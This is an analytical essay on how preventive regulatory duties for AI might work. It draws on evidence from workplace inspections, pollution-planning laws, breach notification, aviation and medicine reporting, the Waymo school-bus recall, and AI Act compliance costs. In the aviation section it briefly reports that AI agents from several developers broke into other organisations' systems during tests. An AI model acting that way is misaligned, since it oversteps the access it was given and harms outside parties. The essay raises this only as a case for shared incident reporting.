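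The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated the evidence as moderate rather than strong. The researchers didn't have the full list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves.

The same researchers then studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. The comparison understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never visited a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited a quarter of the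 others within three years.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented. That excludes what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

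This is good evidence that inspections can work, but a factory is easier to inspect than an AI model. A factory inspector has detailed safety standards to apply and can see whether a saw has a guard. Insurance claims later show how many workers were hurt. An official who inspects hiring software has no comparable standards, and rejected applicants don't file insurance claims that would show how many were harmed.

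The lottery would be easy to copy. A regulator responsible for hundreds of high-risk systems could choose some at random for thorough inspection and compare their error rates with the rest. There are too few frontier developers for this to work with them. Even with 818 firms, the Californian study's results were consistent with both a 2% effect and an 18% one, so a study of a dozen developers would reveal almost nothing.

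### Plans to prevent pollution

Factory inspectors mostly enforce specific rules, whereas Article 9 of the EU AI Act and SB 53 require companies to write and follow their own plans. The closest precedent is a group of laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. These laws required factories to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but didn't specify which measures to take or how much pollution to cut.

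*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories across the country. Factories in states with planning laws cut their toxic chemical releases by more than the others did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical, instead of treating the waste.

Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the United States required food companies to plan for hazards, but they caution that such results are "never guaranteed".

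Some kinds of precaution achieved much more than others. An analysis by the EPA, the US environmental regulator, found that the average project to prevent pollution at its source cut a factory's releases by 9% to 16% in the first year. Substituting or modifying materials cut them by 20%, but changes to operating practices and training cut them by only 5%. Article 9 similarly prioritizes designing out a risk over training people to handle it. If a planning law lets a company choose its own measures, the company may choose training when a redesign would have reduced the risk more.

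The pollution studies rely on releases that factories report themselves, a weakness that studies of AI would share. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that regulators' ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower the releases that factories report, depending on how well officials can verify the figures. A factory that expects officials to check its figures might report more pollution while producing less, whereas a factory that expects no check can report lower releases without reducing them.

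Planning may also have less effect on AI because AI changes faster. A chemical plant can use much the same process for years, so a good plan stays useful. A frontier developer may replace its model several times a year, so its plan may soon describe a model that few people use. Coglianese and Crum favour planning rules because AI has so many uses, but this variety also makes the results harder to measure. Researchers could add up pounds of chemicals across 31,000 factories, but they have no common unit for harms as different as a missed case of sepsis and a stolen password.

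### Telling people about stolen data

All 50 American states require companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. Like AI incident reports, these notices come after a failure, but lawmakers hoped the prospect of sending them would make companies more careful.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that disclosure laws reduced identity theft resulting from data breaches by 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), however, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data.

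The details of the laws may explain some of this disagreement. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared states that adopted different provisions at different times. Basic duties to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3% to 5%. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. But reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies disclose breaches even when they judged the risk to consumers to be low.

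That last result is only weak evidence against a law requiring reports of every AI near miss. Kesari measured reports of identity theft, and a worrying letter might prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored. And near-miss reports would go to officials, who can do more with a minor warning than a customer can.

Disclosure laws are supposed to work partly by driving customers away from careless companies. In 2014 Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared sales over 20 weeks at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with sales at 114 stores farther away. They reasoned that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby, but they found no difference in sales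 between the two groups.

Weekly sales varied so much that the comparison could have missed a fall of up to about 16% at the stores near a rival. Visits varied less, so a fall of more than about 5% in their number is unlikely. The comparison would also miss any customers lost equally by both groups. Still, if customers barely react when a shop loses their own card details, they may react even less when an AI developer reports that an agent attacked someone else. Publishing SB 53 safety plans could help regulators and courts, but customers probably won't enforce them.

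### What reporting contributed in aviation and medicines

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings.

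People who file reports also get limited immunity. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it.

NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, so people in aviation evidently trust the system. The number of crashes it has prevented is much harder to estimate. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, calculated that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But airlines also installed better cockpit warning systems and improved their training in those years, and no study has isolated the effect of the reports.

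AI developers could learn from each other's near misses, as airlines do. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so a warning from the first company might have helped the others. But with so few developers, confidentiality would be harder to preserve, because rivals could often guess whose model had failed. Immunity for people who report would also need a different design, because an engineer at an AI company may be more afraid of her employer than of a regulator, whereas a pilot mainly fears the FAA.

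In medicine, reports from doctors and patients have exposed dangers too rare to find in trials. The United States licensed the infant vaccine RotaShield in August 1998. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. By July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the same problem. Officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine during an investigation, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at about one in 10,000.

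Fifteen reports were enough because the condition was unusual and the reports went to one place. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of harmful reactions to medicines were not reported to regulators, and 85% even in studies of particular serious reactions. Reports can therefore reveal a danger without showing how common it is.

Reports can also take years to lead to action. A 2016 review by Onakpoya and colleagues examined 462 medicines that governments or manufacturers had withdrawn over six decades. In half the cases, at least six years passed between the first report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal. Old reports about a drug remain useful because the molecule does not change. An AI model might be out of use long before anyone had collected enough reports about it, although the next model may share its faults.

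*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues on reporting AI failures, proposes starting with compulsory reports of severe, narrowly defined events and voluntary reports of the rest. This would limit the burden on companies and the number of poor reports. The record in medicine suggests that voluntary reporting would miss most failures, but it could still reveal new kinds of failure.

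### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its problems with school buses show how preventive duties can work together to address a real AI failure, and where those duties can fail.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, learned of this from a news report, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and opened an investigation in October. The federal crash-reporting order didn't cover the incident because there was no crash.

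The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the footage showed Waymo cars illegally passing buses 20 times since August. Outsiders supplied the evidence that made these cases public, though Waymo may have known about some of them.

On 5 November, Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. The district's lawyer then counted five more violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

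Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It refused to suspend the service, saying its recent updates had already made the cars safe enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company called the recall voluntary, but American law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, and NHTSA can order a recall if they don't. The recall was a software update to 3,067 vehicles, so none had to go to a garage.

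The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers often make this mistake too. A software update alone couldn't have corrected the assistant's answer, so Waymo also needed to change how its staff handled such questions.

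The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation may not lead to a citation.

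The regulator's power to investigate probably hastened the recall, which Waymo filed 54 days after the investigation began. The duty to correct defects led to an update within weeks, but the update did not fully solve the problem. The regulator's power to review the recall matters because Waymo had twice expressed confidence in its fix. No law seems to have required Waymo to report the first violations, and a duty to report only crashes or injuries would not cover such violations either.

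Most AI failures would be harder to detect and correct than those of Waymo's cars around school buses. A stop sign on a bus is easy to see, the buses had cameras, and Waymo can update every car it runs. Hiring software makes its decisions where no camera can record them, and a developer that has published its model's weights can't update the copies other people hold.

### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost the provider another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, the two costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had a reason to favour low figures.

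The study behind these estimates, by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, also estimated a much larger cost for a company with no quality management system, which would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules and whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, drew a far more pessimistic conclusion from the same study. It calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. By its estimate, a small company with €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin could pay €400,000 for one high-risk system, or 40% of its annual profit. Researchers at CEPS objected that the Center reached the €31 billion figure by applying the costs of high-risk systems to AI in general and assuming that companies did none of the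 required work already.

All these figures are forecasts made before the Act took its final form. Nobody can measure the real costs until the duties begin, and they will depend partly on technical standards that are still unfinished.

The cost of a quality management system falls most heavily on small firms because much of it is fixed. A €260,000 set-up cost comes to €13,000 per system for a company that sells 20 high-risk systems, but a start-up with one product must bear the full amount for that product. Small firms may also be affected more often than the Commission expected. It assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, but about a third of the 113 European AI start-ups surveyed by the German initiative appliedAI in 2022 thought theirs would be. Those start-ups had an interest in lighter rules, and they were judging a draft that lawmakers later narrowed.

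As a rough calculation, if a start-up spreads the €260,000 over five years and pays €71,400 a year for maintenance, the duties cost it about €123,000 a year. If they reduced harm by 9%, as workplace inspections did, they would be worthwhile only for a system that would otherwise do about €1.4 million of harm a year. If preventing a death is worth €3.5 million, that is equivalent to one death every two and a half years. Triage software in many hospitals could easily do more harm than this, but a program that sorts applications for a few small employers might not.

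### Products that arrive late or never

Rules also do harm when they keep people from using a product that would have helped them. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing competition law, and Meta withheld some of its models there, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Both companies were also lobbying against EU rules, so their explanations deserve some caution. Neither case shows the effect of the AI Act's safety duties, because Apple blamed a different law, Meta's main dispute was about personal data, and most of the Act's duties hadn't taken effect.

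The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, provides better evidence. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They concluded in 2022 that the law had caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that launches of new apps had fallen by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but others would probably have been useful. The GDPR applied to almost every app that handled Europeans' data, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties should affect a smaller share of products.

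Frontier developers are less likely to leave a market as large as the EU because of a duty to file safety reports. An order to withdraw a model is much more disruptive than a reporting duty. US export controls in June 2026 left all Claude Fable 5 users, including hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong, without the model for nearly three weeks.

### Regulators who understand the technology

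Enforcing these duties requires people who can read the reports and inspect the systems. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The difference gives some idea of how much more companies can offer the same engineers, although Amazon's investment wasn't a safety budget. State governments have even less expertise, and most state legislatures have no technical advisers.

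An AI inspection would also cost more than a factory inspection. Three engineers at $1,000 a day each, examining one system for four working weeks, would cost $60,000, almost 18 times as much as a federal workplace inspection. The AI inspection would have to prevent about 18 times as much harm to be equally good value. That is plausible for a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users, but not for every program that ranks job applicants.

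Regulators with a small staff can prevent more harm by choosing carefully what to inspect. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal workplace safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. The agency could predict injuries from years of records, but AI regulators are only starting to collect theirs, so their first inspections will probably prevent less harm for the money than later ones.
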